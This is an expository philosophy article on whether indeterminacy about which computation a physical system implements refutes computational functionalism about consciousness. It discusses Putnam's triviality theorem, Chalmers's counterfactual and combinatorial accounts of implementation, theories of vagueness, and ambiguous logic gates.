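# Implementation indeterminacy as an argument against computational functionalism

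## What are computational functionalism, implementation and vagueness?

Computational functionalism is the view that being conscious is a matter of carrying out the right kind of computation, whatever the system is made of. One argument against it is that there is sometimes no definite fact about which computation a physical system carries out, but there is always a definite fact about whether the system has experiences and what they are. If both premises are true, consciousness is not a matter of computation.

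Philosophers have put the argument in several ways. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, defended a closely related conditional. He argued that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp rather than vague, and is right to be sharp, then common versions of functionalism are false, as are common versions of the identity theory, which holds that conscious states are brain states. Much of the dispute depends on what the terms in that conditional mean.

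### Consciousness and the functionalist view of it

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. This definition doesn't help newcomers much, and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, prefers to define the term by example. A person feels mild pain when they pinch the back of one hand and has visual sensations when they look around the room. They also know who was US president in 2010, even when they aren't thinking about it, and have processes that keep them upright as they walk. Phenomenal consciousness is the obvious property that the pain and the visual sensations share and that, on standard views, the idle knowledge and the balancing processes lack.

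Writers state computational functionalism at different strengths. *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, an online essay by a former believer, defines it as the view that a thing is conscious if and only if it implements a particular kind of program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that mental states "supervene on (or are constituted by)" computational functions. Supervenience means that two systems cannot differ in their experience without differing in what they compute. Constitution is the stronger claim that having the experience is nothing more than carrying out the computation.

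The distinction between sufficiency and identity matters more for the argument. One can hold that the right computation is *sufficient* for consciousness without holding that consciousness *is* the carrying out of that computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes a sufficiency claim about minds in general, that there is a class of abstract machines such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. A dualist, who thinks experience is over and above the physical world, can accept this. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the right organisation might give rise to experience through a law of nature linking the physical to the mental, much as a mass gives rise to a gravitational field.

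Computational functionalism proper is the claim that being conscious just is implementing a certain computation. If so, then whenever it is unsettled whether a system implements that computation, it is also unsettled whether the system is conscious. This makes the identity claim more vulnerable to indeterminacy about implementation than the bare sufficiency claim, which covers only systems that clearly implement the computation. A dualist who accepts only the sufficiency claim could suppose that a law of nature settles exactly which borderline systems are conscious.

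People hold the view mainly because the same organisation can exist in different materials. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, traces this idea to Hilary Putnam, one of functionalism's founders, who was inspired by the way different computers can run the same program. The rival theory at the time was the identity theory. Its stock example, which nobody meant very seriously, was that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre). Dogs, fish and octopuses probably feel pain, but their nervous systems differ enough from ours that no one kind of neural circuit is likely to be found in all of them. A theory that ties pain to human circuitry would rule out pain in animals that lack it. Functionalists instead tie pain to a pattern of causes and effects among internal states, which very different nervous systems could share.

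*Two flavors of computational functionalism* lists other support for the view: the success of computational models of cognition, and Chalmers's thought experiment in which silicon chips take over the work of a brain's neurons. Some researchers adopt the view for convenience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Patrick Butlin and colleagues took it as a working hypothesis because it turns theories of consciousness into lists of properties one can check for.

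None of this proves computational functionalism. Octopuses can feel pain, so pain does not require human neurons, but what an octopus shares with us might be some kind of organisation other than a computation. Campero and colleagues point out that computational organisation is only one kind, and an abstract one.

It also matters what "the right computation" means. Two programs can compute the same function, giving the same output for every input, in quite different ways. Chalmers imagines one machine that prints zero whatever it receives, and another that receives a number, works out at length whether it is prime, and then prints zero either way. Most functionalists about consciousness would want to count these machines as different, since they care about how a system gets from input to output. So they need a way to describe a system's inner workings without specifying what it is made of.

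### Finite-state automata and what it takes to implement one

The simplest such description is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine defined by a finite list of states, inputs and outputs, together with rules for moving between states. A lamp with a push-button is an example with two states.

| Current state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | no press | OFF | dark |
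| OFF | press | ON | light |
| ON | no press | ON | light |
| ON | press | OFF | dark |

Those four rules fully define the automaton. They contain nothing about wires or bulbs, so a man with a lantern could follow them as well as a circuit could. Some automata are simpler and take no input. The one discussed most in this literature has two states, A and B, and two rules: from A go to B, and from B go to A. Once started, it can only run ABABAB.

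Implementation is the relation between an automaton, which is a mathematical object, and a physical system, such as a lamp, that carries out its computation. On the simplest account, which goes back to Putnam, we sort the system's physical states into groups and assign each group to a state of the automaton. This assignment is called a mapping. The system implements the automaton if its physical states follow one another in the order the automaton's rules specify. Grouping is unavoidable because a real object passes through far more physical states than any automaton has. Engineers routinely group states when they count any voltage within a certain range as a 1.

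The simple account is too easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If we assign T and T+2 to the state 0, and T+1 and T+3 to the state 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A two-state alternating automaton goes through the same sequence, so the rock implements that automaton on the simple account. Putnam himself later generalised this argument into a theorem that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton that has no inputs, and he took the result to refute computational functionalism.

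Most people would say the rock is not really computing anything, and the stricter account of implementation is meant to explain why. On this account, the physical states must match the automaton's states on the observed occasion, and they *would have* to match had things gone otherwise, which is why philosophers call the account counterfactual. Let *f* be the mapping from the physical system to the automaton, and suppose the automaton has a rule that takes state S and input I to state S′ and output O. In Chalmers's version, whenever the system is in a physical state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receives a physical input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I, this must cause it to enter some state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = S′ and to produce some output *o* with *f*(*o*) = O. The same must hold for every rule of the automaton, including rules that never come into play.

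The rock fails this test. If it reached temperature T in the evening, it would probably cool instead of going on to T+1. The lamp passes, even on a night when nobody touches the button, because a press would have switched it on. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes the same point with an adding machine. To be an adder, a device must correctly answer the sums people give it, and it must also be true that it would have answered the others correctly. In Chalmers's example, a videotape of a person's life might run through the same sequence of states as the person did, but it could not have gone differently in response to different circumstances.

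The stricter account also requires the transitions to be reliable. A stray photon should not switch the lamp from ON to OFF. A hammer blow will, but nobody thinks this shows that the lamp never implemented the automaton. Sprevak expects the amount of disturbance a system must withstand to vary with context, and Chalmers himself writes that the right transition must follow in all situations "(or perhaps most)", where "most" is vague.

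### Borderline cases

A term is vague if it can have borderline cases, in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that the term applies. "Bald" is the usual example. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) contrasts Picasso, who was bald, with the Count of Monte Cristo, who was not. For some men in between, it seems wrong to insist on either answer, and nothing in our use of the word fixes the number of hairs at which baldness begins. "Exactly equal to 4", by contrast, is precise, because a number either equals 4 or doesn't, however close it is.

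A case is borderline in the full sense only if no possible inquiry would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. Calculating his body mass index may settle the question. If it does, she merely lacked information, and he is not a borderline case in the full sense. Similarly, the fact that biologists do not know whether fish are conscious is not, by itself, evidence that fish are borderline conscious.

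Vagueness is a philosophical problem because of a very old paradox, the sorites. A one-day-old human being is a child. If a human being is a child on a given day, surely they are still a child the day after. Applying the second claim 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that a person of about a hundred is a child. The obvious response is to reject the second claim, but in standard logic that means accepting that childhood ends on some particular day.

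There are three main responses. Epistemicists accept that there is such a day but hold that we cannot know which it is, so they regard vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Supervaluationists hold that there are many admissible ways to sharpen "child", and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The third group assigns borderline statements a third truth value, no truth value, or a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

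The argument about consciousness mostly does not depend on which of these theories of vagueness is right. Epistemicists are the difficult case, because they think every vague term has a sharp but hidden boundary and so reject talk of "no definite fact". Schwitzgebel suggests they ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "being in the lowest orbital", said of a hydrogen atom's electron, since even epistemicists can see a difference between those two.

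Borderline consciousness, if there is any, would not be faint or blurry consciousness. A person who pictures a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles is definitely having an experience, even though its content is indefinite. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares consciousness to a light, which is on if it gives out any light at all, however dim. Schwitzgebel thinks there are borderline cases of consciousness and Simon thinks there are none, but they agree that dim consciousness would not be a borderline case.

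### Two things often mistaken for vagueness

A system can also fit several descriptions equally well even when none of them is vague. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The output voltage is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both inputs are high, and otherwise it is low (0.2 to 0.7 volts). The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for "true" and OR if low voltage does, though its physical behaviour is the same in both cases. They conclude that it is indeterminate which of the two the gate computes, because neither labelling is better justified than the other.

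Yet the gate is not a borderline case, because its voltages are well within their ranges and both truth tables are exact. It is more like an ambiguous word than a vague one. "Child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person, and a speaker can resolve that ambiguity by saying which was meant. But specifying the second sense doesn't settle whether a certain teenager is still a child. Simon insists on distinguishing vagueness from indeterminacy: "There is more to vagueness than indeterminacy."

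The argument against computational functionalism has two versions. The vagueness version rests on borderline cases of implementing one computation, and the plurality version rests on one system meeting the conditions for several computations at once. The plurality version applies more widely, because it affects even those who claim only that the right computation is sufficient for an experience. If two computations are each sufficient for a different experience, and one system clearly carries out both, they have to say that both experiences occur.

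Dependence on an observer is a separate issue. Sprevak defines realism about computation as the view that one can explain what implementation is without mentioning anyone's beliefs or interests, and anti-realism as the denial of that view. Realism seems safe on both accounts of implementation above, because a suitable mapping either exists or does not, whether or not anybody has noticed it or has a use for it. The gate's two labellings are both available even if nobody is there to apply them. An anti-realist adds that what the gate computes depends on what someone takes it to be computing. This would be a serious problem for explaining minds by computation, since the explanation would already include minds, but it has no particular connection with vagueness. Something can depend on an observer and still be definite, as whether the church is to the left of the pub depends on where one stands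 but has a definite answer from most places.

Informal statements of the argument tend to conflate vagueness with observer-dependence. The online essay *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* denies that consciousness is computation because consciousness "is not a fuzzy property of a map". "Fuzzy" implies that computation is vague, and "of a map" implies that it depends on whoever draws the map. A functionalist could refute the second objection by showing that implementation is a perfectly objective relation, but would still have to answer the first.

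## How does the argument run, and is it valid?

The argument needs three premises:

1. Functionalism: being conscious is implementing a certain computation.
2. The determinacy premise: there is always a definite fact about whether a system is conscious.
3. The indeterminacy premise: there could be a system for which there is no definite fact about whether it implements that computation.

Global workspace theory illustrates the conflict. It holds, roughly, that information in a brain becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Suppose this sharing is the right computation, so that being conscious just is sharing information widely enough. An engineer could presumably build a system that shares information with only half of the processes that might use it. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness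 (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, an online essay, calls such cases "gray-area half-ignitions". If there is no fact about whether half is enough, then there is no fact about whether this system is conscious, which contradicts the determinacy premise.

Functionalists can choose the computation, so the indeterminacy premise has to hold for every computation they might plausibly name. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* gives one reason to expect that it will. The physical grounds that theorists have proposed for consciousness, such as workspace activity and re-entrant neural loops, come in degrees, so any exact cut-off would be arbitrary.

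### The derivation

Let C be "the system is conscious", I be "it implements the right computation", and D mean "it is determinate that". Then D¬C means the system is determinately unconscious. This is stronger than ¬DC, which means only that the system is not determinately conscious. A borderline implementer is a system for which neither DI nor D¬I is true.

The derivation uses one principle about determinacy: if it is determinate that A implies B, and determinate that A, then it is determinate that B. For a borderline implementer, the steps are:

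1. D(C ↔ I), by functionalism.
2. DC or D¬C, by the determinacy premise.
3. Neither DI nor D¬I, by the indeterminacy premise.
4. Suppose DC. Line 1 gives D(C → I), so DI. This contradicts line 3.
5. Suppose D¬C. Line 1 also gives D(¬C → ¬I), so D¬I. This contradicts line 3 too.
6. Line 2 allows no other option, so lines 1 to 3 cannot all be true.

The argument is therefore valid, but we can't tell from its validity which premise to give up. Schwitzgebel runs similar reasoning in the opposite direction. He assumes that consciousness has a natural basis, observes that the proposed bases come in degrees, and concludes that consciousness has borderline cases. He grants that someone who is sure there are no borderline cases could instead reject the assumption of a natural basis.

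The derivation reasons by cases, so its logic needs some care. Cobreros (2011) explains in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* that supervaluationist logic agrees with classical logic until the language contains an operator like D, when some classically valid patterns of inference fail. These failures come from the step from A to DA, which supervaluationists accept because they equate truth with truth on every admissible sharpening. None of the six lines takes that step, so supervaluationists can accept the derivation.

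The conclusion needs to be stated more carefully. Lines 2 and 3 refute D(C ↔ I), the claim that functionalism is *determinately* true. Take a system that is definitely conscious but only a borderline implementer. The sentence "it is conscious if and only if it implements the computation" is true on the sharpenings of "implements" that include the system and false on those that exclude it. A supervaluationist will say that the sentence is neither true nor false. So functionalism is not true, but the argument has not shown that it is false.

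The same issue comes up in the philosophy of perception. Representationalism is the view that what a perceptual experience is like depends on what it represents. In *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, Perkins argues that, given some plausible assumptions, this view is provably inconsistent with a form of supervaluationism. One possible response is that representationalism is true but not fully determinate, which Perkins thinks is worth investigating further despite several challenges. Functionalists who separate truth from determinate truth could say the same about functionalism and keep their verdicts on every clear implementer and every clear non-implementer. But this would be an odd position for anyone who thought they had discovered what consciousness *is*.

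### Functionalists who claim less

Line 1 makes the right computation both sufficient and necessary for consciousness. If a functionalist claims only that it is sufficient, D(I → C), line 4 no longer follows, because it depends on the conditional from C to I. Line 5 still follows, so a borderline implementer cannot be determinately unconscious. But it can be determinately conscious, so there is no contradiction. Anyone who also accepts the determinacy premise must conclude that every borderline implementer is conscious, since line 5 rules out the alternative.

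The dualist who leaves borderline systems to a law of nature claims even less: only that anything that *clearly* implements the computation is conscious.

| Claim | What it implies about a borderline implementer, given the determinacy premise |
|---|---|
| Clear implementation is sufficient: DI → DC | It may be conscious or unconscious |
| The computation is sufficient: D(I → C) | It is determinately conscious |
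| The computation is necessary: D(C → I) | It is determinately unconscious |
| The computation is both: D(C ↔ I) | Contradiction |

The claim that implementing the computation is sufficient for consciousness does not, on its own, imply that anything is unconscious, so it can't be used to show that a rock has no experience. It also doesn't explain where consciousness stops. Suppose each system in a long series is a slightly worse implementer than the one before, and the last plainly doesn't implement the computation at all. If every borderline implementer is conscious, and there is always a definite fact about whether a system is conscious, then consciousness either stops abruptly once the borderline cases have run out or never stops. Dualists can accept these limits because they never meant the computation to be a complete account of consciousness, but someone who wanted to say what consciousness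 is would be abandoning that aim.

### Indeterminacy about which property consciousness is

A different functionalist keeps the identity claim and says that consciousness is an exact computational property, but that it is indeterminate which one. Suppose one candidate is the property of sharing information with at least 60 per cent of a system's processes, and another is the property of sharing it with at least 70 per cent. Our use of the word "conscious" does not determine which of these properties it refers to.

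This proposal conflicts with the determinacy premise, even though each candidate is precise. Suppose a system shares information with 65 per cent of its processes. If it is determinately conscious, the 70 per cent candidate is wrong, and if it is determinately unconscious, the 60 per cent candidate is wrong. The same reasoning applies to any two candidates that disagree about some possible system, so if the determinacy premise holds for all possible systems, at least one of the two must be wrong. Anyone who says it is indeterminate which computational property consciousness is must therefore also say it is indeterminate whether some possible systems are conscious.

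This functionalist can still keep much of what makes the determinacy premise attractive. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it holds on every way of making the word "conscious" precise, so they can accept that consciousness is a precise property and that every system either is conscious or is not ("C or ¬C"). The argument requires the stronger claim that every system is either determinately conscious or determinately not conscious ("DC or D¬C"). People who feel that a system must be either conscious or not may not have considered which of these two claims they believe.

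The philosopher David Papineau defends indeterminacy of roughly this kind. As Schwitzgebel reports, Papineau thinks "consciousness" could refer to a certain neural state, to a functional state that always accompanies it in ordinary cases, or to one of several representational states. He compares it to an old Inuit word for whale oil when a petroleum product that looked and worked the same came into use. Probably nothing determined whether the word referred to a chemical type, which would exclude the new product, or to anything with the right look and use, which would include it.

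Antony replied in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) that Papineau's argument does not establish its conclusion. Schwitzgebel doubts the idea for a different reason. He holds that the term refers to the obvious feature our experiences share, so there is little doubt about what kind of property it is, and only its boundary is indeterminate. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, is less troubled by having several candidates and argues that different groups of scientists may legitimately stipulate which one they mean. Chin also quotes Chalmers's objection that whether a mouse or a virus has experience is not a matter "for stipulation".

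A functionalist could reject the indeterminacy premise by insisting that one exact computational property is determinately the right one. Schwitzgebel considers a series of such properties, "consciousness₁", "consciousness₂" and so on, that differ only in how large a workspace they require. He thinks the evidence counts against an important change at every threshold. If nothing important changes at the favoured threshold, it is hard to see why anyone should care about that property and not its neighbour.

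### Borderline cases and rival computations

According to D, there is a definite fact. If there isn't one, the reason doesn't matter to the derivation, so it would apply equally to indeterminacy without vagueness. Simon takes an example of this from Saul Kripke, who argued that nothing about our past use of "plus" fixes what it means for sums we have never done. If Kripke is right, it may be indeterminate what "67 plus 58" comes to, even though "plus" isn't a vague word.

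The vagueness and plurality versions of the argument need not succeed or fail together, because a system can implement several computations without any indeterminacy.

*The Computational Model of Consciousness is Ill-Defined*, a blog post, describes a computer that emulates a person and prints sentences in English. It also describes an invented language, Shilnge, in which every sentence is also an English sentence, but descriptions of happy events mean something sad and vice versa. When the machine prints that it is happy, an English reader takes it to be emulating a happy person, and a Shilnge reader a sad one. Many functionalists would reply that the readers disagree only about what the outputs mean, and that the same computation is running either way. But suppose we grant that there are two computations here, one sufficient for happiness and the other for sadness, and that the machine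 meets the conditions for both equally well.

On the mapping accounts of implementation, the machine then implements both computations, so nothing is indeterminate. The functionalist has to say that both a happy experience and a sad one occur in the machine, which the blog post lists as a possible reply. To get a contradiction, a critic must also assume that a system can have only one total experience at a time, or that it contains only one subject, and neither assumption follows from the determinacy premise.

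Alternatively, the critic could say that only one of the two computations counts, and that there is no fact about which. One of them definitely counts, and either is sufficient for *some* experience, so the machine is definitely conscious. But there is no fact about whether it is happy or sad. The critic therefore needs the stronger determinacy premise, that there is always a definite fact about what a system's experience is like. The plain premise is enough only if one of the rival computations would produce no experience.

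The vagueness version needs only the premise that there is always a fact about *whether* a system is conscious, while the plurality version usually needs a stronger premise, that there is always a fact about *what* the system experiences or *how many* subjects it contains. Someone could accept the first premise and doubt the stronger ones. The premise about what a system experiences also needs careful wording, because Simon, who thinks "conscious" has no borderline cases, allows that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. The premise is compatible with this if the experience itself has a definite feel and only our words for it are vague.

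We can be less confident about the number of subjects. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, relies on the firm intuition that copying a person molecule by molecule should leave us with two persons. Pruss argues that standard functionalism yields three, or perhaps only one, and rejects functionalism for that reason. But the count seems less certain in other cases. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a spatially distributed mind, modelled on one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, that is neither determinately one subject nor determinately many. Such a mind could still have many definite experiences.

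### Objective experience and computation as description

Informal statements of the argument often replace "determinate" with "objective". McLean's 2024 essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* assumes that there is an objective fact about whether a physical process has an experience and what that experience is. The essay defines functionalism as the claim that the right program is "necessary and sufficient" for consciousness, and that the program specifies every aspect of the experience. This definition rules out the reply that the right program is sufficient but not necessary. It also means that two programs for different experiences conflict if one system can have only one experience. A functionalist who held that the program settles only whether there is experience, and that the hardware settles the details, could answer the plurality version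 more easily.

McLean's argument, which contrasts computation as map with experience as territory, is valid, but it rests on observer-dependence and not on the premises of the derivation. The same reasoning appears in the blog post about Shilnge and in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which describes computation as "a mapmaker-dependent description".

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept part of this. They agree that a single voltage trace can be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices, and that nothing in the physics favours either reading. But they deny that implementation depends on such readings, because a circuit's voltages open and close gates whatever anyone takes them to stand for. If they are right, the central premise of the map-and-territory argument is false, but the vagueness version is not refuted.

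People in online debates sometimes argue more bluntly that vagueness exists only in descriptions, so an exact conscious state cannot be identical with something vague. This helps the functionalist, because if vagueness exists only in descriptions, there is no vague property of implementing the right computation for consciousness to differ from. There are only many exact computational properties, and the phrase "implements the right computation" does not specify which one is meant. Perkins, who argues that there are no vague properties, would presumably describe the situation this way. The functionalist can then say that consciousness is one of these exact properties, and the dispute returns to whether anything could single one out.

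### From a sharp concept to a sharp property

The determinacy premise is about conscious systems, but its best-known defenders argue mainly about the *concept* of consciousness, or the word. Antony's 2006 conditional allows for this difference by requiring the concept to be both sharp and correct. It counts against common forms of dualism as well as functionalism and the identity theory. As Simon explains, the leading analyses of consciousness use vague terms, so if "phenomenally conscious" is not vague, none of them can be more than approximately correct.

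The rules of a finite-state automaton are already exact, so a functionalist can't get beyond "approximately correct" just by making the rules more precise. A fully sharp functionalism would also need a precise standard for how reliably a physical system must follow them.

Antony argued in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008) that the concept is sharp, because we can't conceive of borderline cases in the way a vague concept requires. Even if this argument succeeds, it establishes only half of the conditional's "if" clause, which also requires the concept to be correct.

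Schwitzgebel doubts that we can assume consciousness is all-or-nothing. In the year 1500, he suggests, people might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that being alive is all-or-nothing. The truth was closer to the reverse. Both concepts still referred to something real, because people had good examples to point to. Like "alive", "conscious" could seem to be a sharp concept but refer to a property with borderline cases.

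One reply is that consciousness is special because we are acquainted with it directly. Philip Goff argues that attending to an experience can reveal its essence, which would leave much less room for a mistake like the one about life. Schwitzgebel answers that most naturalists reject such a strong claim about introspection. He also doubts that knowing something's essence helps us judge its borderline cases. For example, we may know that gold is the element with 79 protons and still not know what to say when some of the protons are an intermediate distance from the rest.

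Antony similarly suggests that we might replace our sharp concept of consciousness with a graded one as our empirical knowledge improves, and he draws a parallel with the history of the concept of life.

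## Can it be indeterminate which computation a system implements?

Putnam offered the most sweeping support for the indeterminacy premise in 1988, when he claimed to have proved that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. A system is open if its surroundings can affect it, as sunlight and gravity affect a rock, so almost everything is open. If Putnam is right, a rock carries out the same computation as a brain, so the brain's computation is not special. Critics have found ways to block the theorem, but weaker results survive their objections and are still a problem for computational functionalism.

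### Putnam's theorem

The proof relies on the physical assumption that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam argued that radiation and gravity from natural clocks leave a system slightly different at every moment. Chalmers points out that these influences might sometimes cancel out, but he grants the assumption because a theorem about systems that never repeat a state would still be striking.

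In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) use the example of a system that changes once a minute from 12:00 to 12:07, passing through eight states, S0 to S7. Here are two ways of assigning 1s and 0s to those states.

| Assignment | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
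| By halves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system does the same thing in both rows, and nothing about it gives us a reason to prefer one row over the other. Its states must not repeat, because if S4 were the same state as S0, that state would have to count as both 1 and 0 in the lower row.

We can also map the system's physical states to the states of an automaton. The string 10101010 is a run of the two-state automaton that alternates forever. No two-state automaton without inputs can run through 11110000, because state 1 would have to lead sometimes to 1 and sometimes to 0. But a five-state automaton can produce that string if its first four states each print 1 and lead to the next, and the last prints 0 and leads back to itself. If we assign S0 to S3 to the first four states in order, and S4 to S7 to the last, the system goes through this automaton's states too. We can do the same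 for any automaton without inputs by listing the states it would go through and assigning the physical states to them in that order.

The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. He suggested that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor, because so much is going on among the wall's molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's structure. Sprevak notes that Searle has not shown that the pattern exists, and that his argument depends on the wall being large (a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms). Putnam's proof avoids both problems because it constructs the mapping and also applies to small systems.

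Taken at face value, though, the theorem implies that every system *definitely* implements every automaton without inputs, so it produces no borderline cases. Putnam objected that organisms have "too many" functional organisations, which is a complaint about plurality. This objection also threatens functionalism more directly than the argument about determinacy does. If one of those automata is sufficient for consciousness, then rocks are conscious, and a critic who finds that absurd needs no premise about definite facts.

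### What Chalmers's reply blocks

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groups. Sprevak adds that ordinary computers also use scattered groups of physical states, such as signals in many different components.

Chalmers argues instead that the rock fails the counterfactual test in two ways. First, the transitions that did happen were not reliable. To show that one state leads to the next, Putnam used information about everything that would strike the rock during the following interval, and with slightly different weather the rock would have gone into some other state. Second, the mapping covers only one run of the automaton and leaves out every rule that run did not use.

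Chalmers then showed that the counterfactual test is not enough. Suppose a rock contains a wristwatch and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone puts it. Take an automaton in which states A and B alternate, and so do C and D. Assign successive watch readings to A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. The transitions are reliable because the watch is reliable. And if the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore passes the counterfactual test for every automaton without inputs.

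Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow fixed paths. Inputs make the paths branch, and a clock can't track the branches because it runs the same way whatever the input. But a system that records all its inputs ends up in a different state after each possible history, and we can map each of these states to the state the automaton would have reached after the same history. For example, if the earlier machine that prints zero whatever it receives is fitted with a recorder and a dial, it also implements the automaton that tests for prime numbers before printing zero. By the same reasoning, any two people who behave alike would implement the same automata as long as both carried a video camera and a dial. Functionalism would then come close to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed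 to behave.

Chalmers's remedy was to give the states structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, like the contents of a computer's memory cells, and the rules specify how each value depends on the earlier ones. To implement it, a system must have a separate physical part for each item on the list, and those parts must affect one another as the rules specify. A watch and a dial have too few parts to implement an automaton whose states list a thousand values. He thinks very few physical systems meet the conditions for a complex automaton of this kind.

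But some systems that shouldn't meet the conditions still do. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives the example of a weighing scale. A small version has three weights of 1, 2 and 4 units, each with its own place on the scale. The presence or absence of each weight represents a binary digit, and the pointer shows the resulting number, from 0 to 7, as the total weight. If we label the pointer positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 "prime" and the others "not prime", the scale meets the conditions for a prime-number tester, though all it does is add. It meets them because the weights are in separate places and the pointer would have moved to the correct position for any other combination.

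Mallah's repair rules out assignments in which the physical state carries more information about the earlier values than the abstract state does. This excludes the scale, where a pointer at 5 shows exactly which weights are present but the answer "prime" leaves four possibilities open. The trick of relying on whoever draws the mapping depends on that extra information, so the repair seems to address the right problem. Mallah admits that the rule as first stated also excludes some genuine computers and needs loosening.

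Sprevak is more pessimistic. He argues that separate regions of a rock are themselves open systems, so Putnam's construction can start again in each region, with the borders between regions serving as inputs and outputs. The parts of a real computer also don't have to be in separate places, because a device could store different values in different radio frequencies that fill the same space. Sprevak thinks that Chalmers was right to require independent parts, but that nobody has yet explained independence without referring to minds.

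Other critics doubt that counterfactuals should matter at all. Chalmers mentions the philosopher Tim Maudlin's question of whether cutting an idle connection in a brain could change the person's experience. The cut changes what the brain would have done in some other circumstances, but everything it actually does stays the same. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, also starts from Putnam's notion of computation, though it doesn't try to defend his whole theorem. If these critics are right, functionalists lose their best argument against the claim that a rock implements the same computations as a brain.

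Most later writers have nevertheless accepted some restriction of the kind Chalmers wanted, and have asked what indeterminacy remains. Hemmo and Shenker use the name "Multiple-Computations Theorem" for the modest claim that, even under the stricter accounts, some fairly simple systems implement more than one computation at once. They regard this claim as uncontroversial, and Chalmers accepts it.

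### Regrouping the states of a gate

Much of this remaining plurality is harmless to functionalism. Sprevak points out that an ordinary computer may implement a finite-state automaton, a Turing machine and Microsoft Word at the same time. Anything that implements a complicated automaton also implements the simpler ones we get by ignoring some of its distinctions, and even a rock implements the automaton that has one state and stays in it. If a brain implements the computation that consciousness consists in, it does not matter that it also implements trivial ones. The critic needs a system that implements two rich computations, neither of which is just a simplified version of the other.

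Shagrir's example of such indeterminacy in *Computation, implementation, cognition* starts with an electronic gate that distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). The gate outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe it as a logic gate with only the values 0 and 1, we have to group the middle range with either low or high.

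| Inputs | Output | Cut at 5 volts (only high is 1) | Cut at 2.5 volts (middle and high are 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the cut at 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. With the cut at 2.5 volts, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both descriptions are true of every input the gate could receive, including those it never receives, so both pass the counterfactual test. They also involve the same voltages in the same wires at the same moment. Neither uses the scattered groups of states that made Putnam's rock example seem contrived.

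The test still rules out grouping low with high. Two low inputs produce a low output, while a low and a high input produce a middle one. This grouping would count those inputs as the same but their outputs as different, so the system would not be a logic gate. A system's physical behaviour therefore limits which groupings are possible, and in this case it leaves two.

### Regrouping and relabelling

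The two-range gate that Fresco and colleagues describe can also be read as AND or OR, but both readings use the same grouping of voltages and differ only in which group is labelled "true" and which "false".

A functionalist who cares only about structure can reply that nothing important is unsettled here. The gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, and "AND" and "OR" are two ways of describing that, just as a chess game is the same game if we call the white pieces black and the black pieces white. For some functions, such as NOT, swapping 0 and 1 throughout the table gives the same table again, so there aren't even two descriptions. Fresco and colleagues show that any circuit built entirely from components with this property also has it, so relabelling cannot make its function indeterminate.

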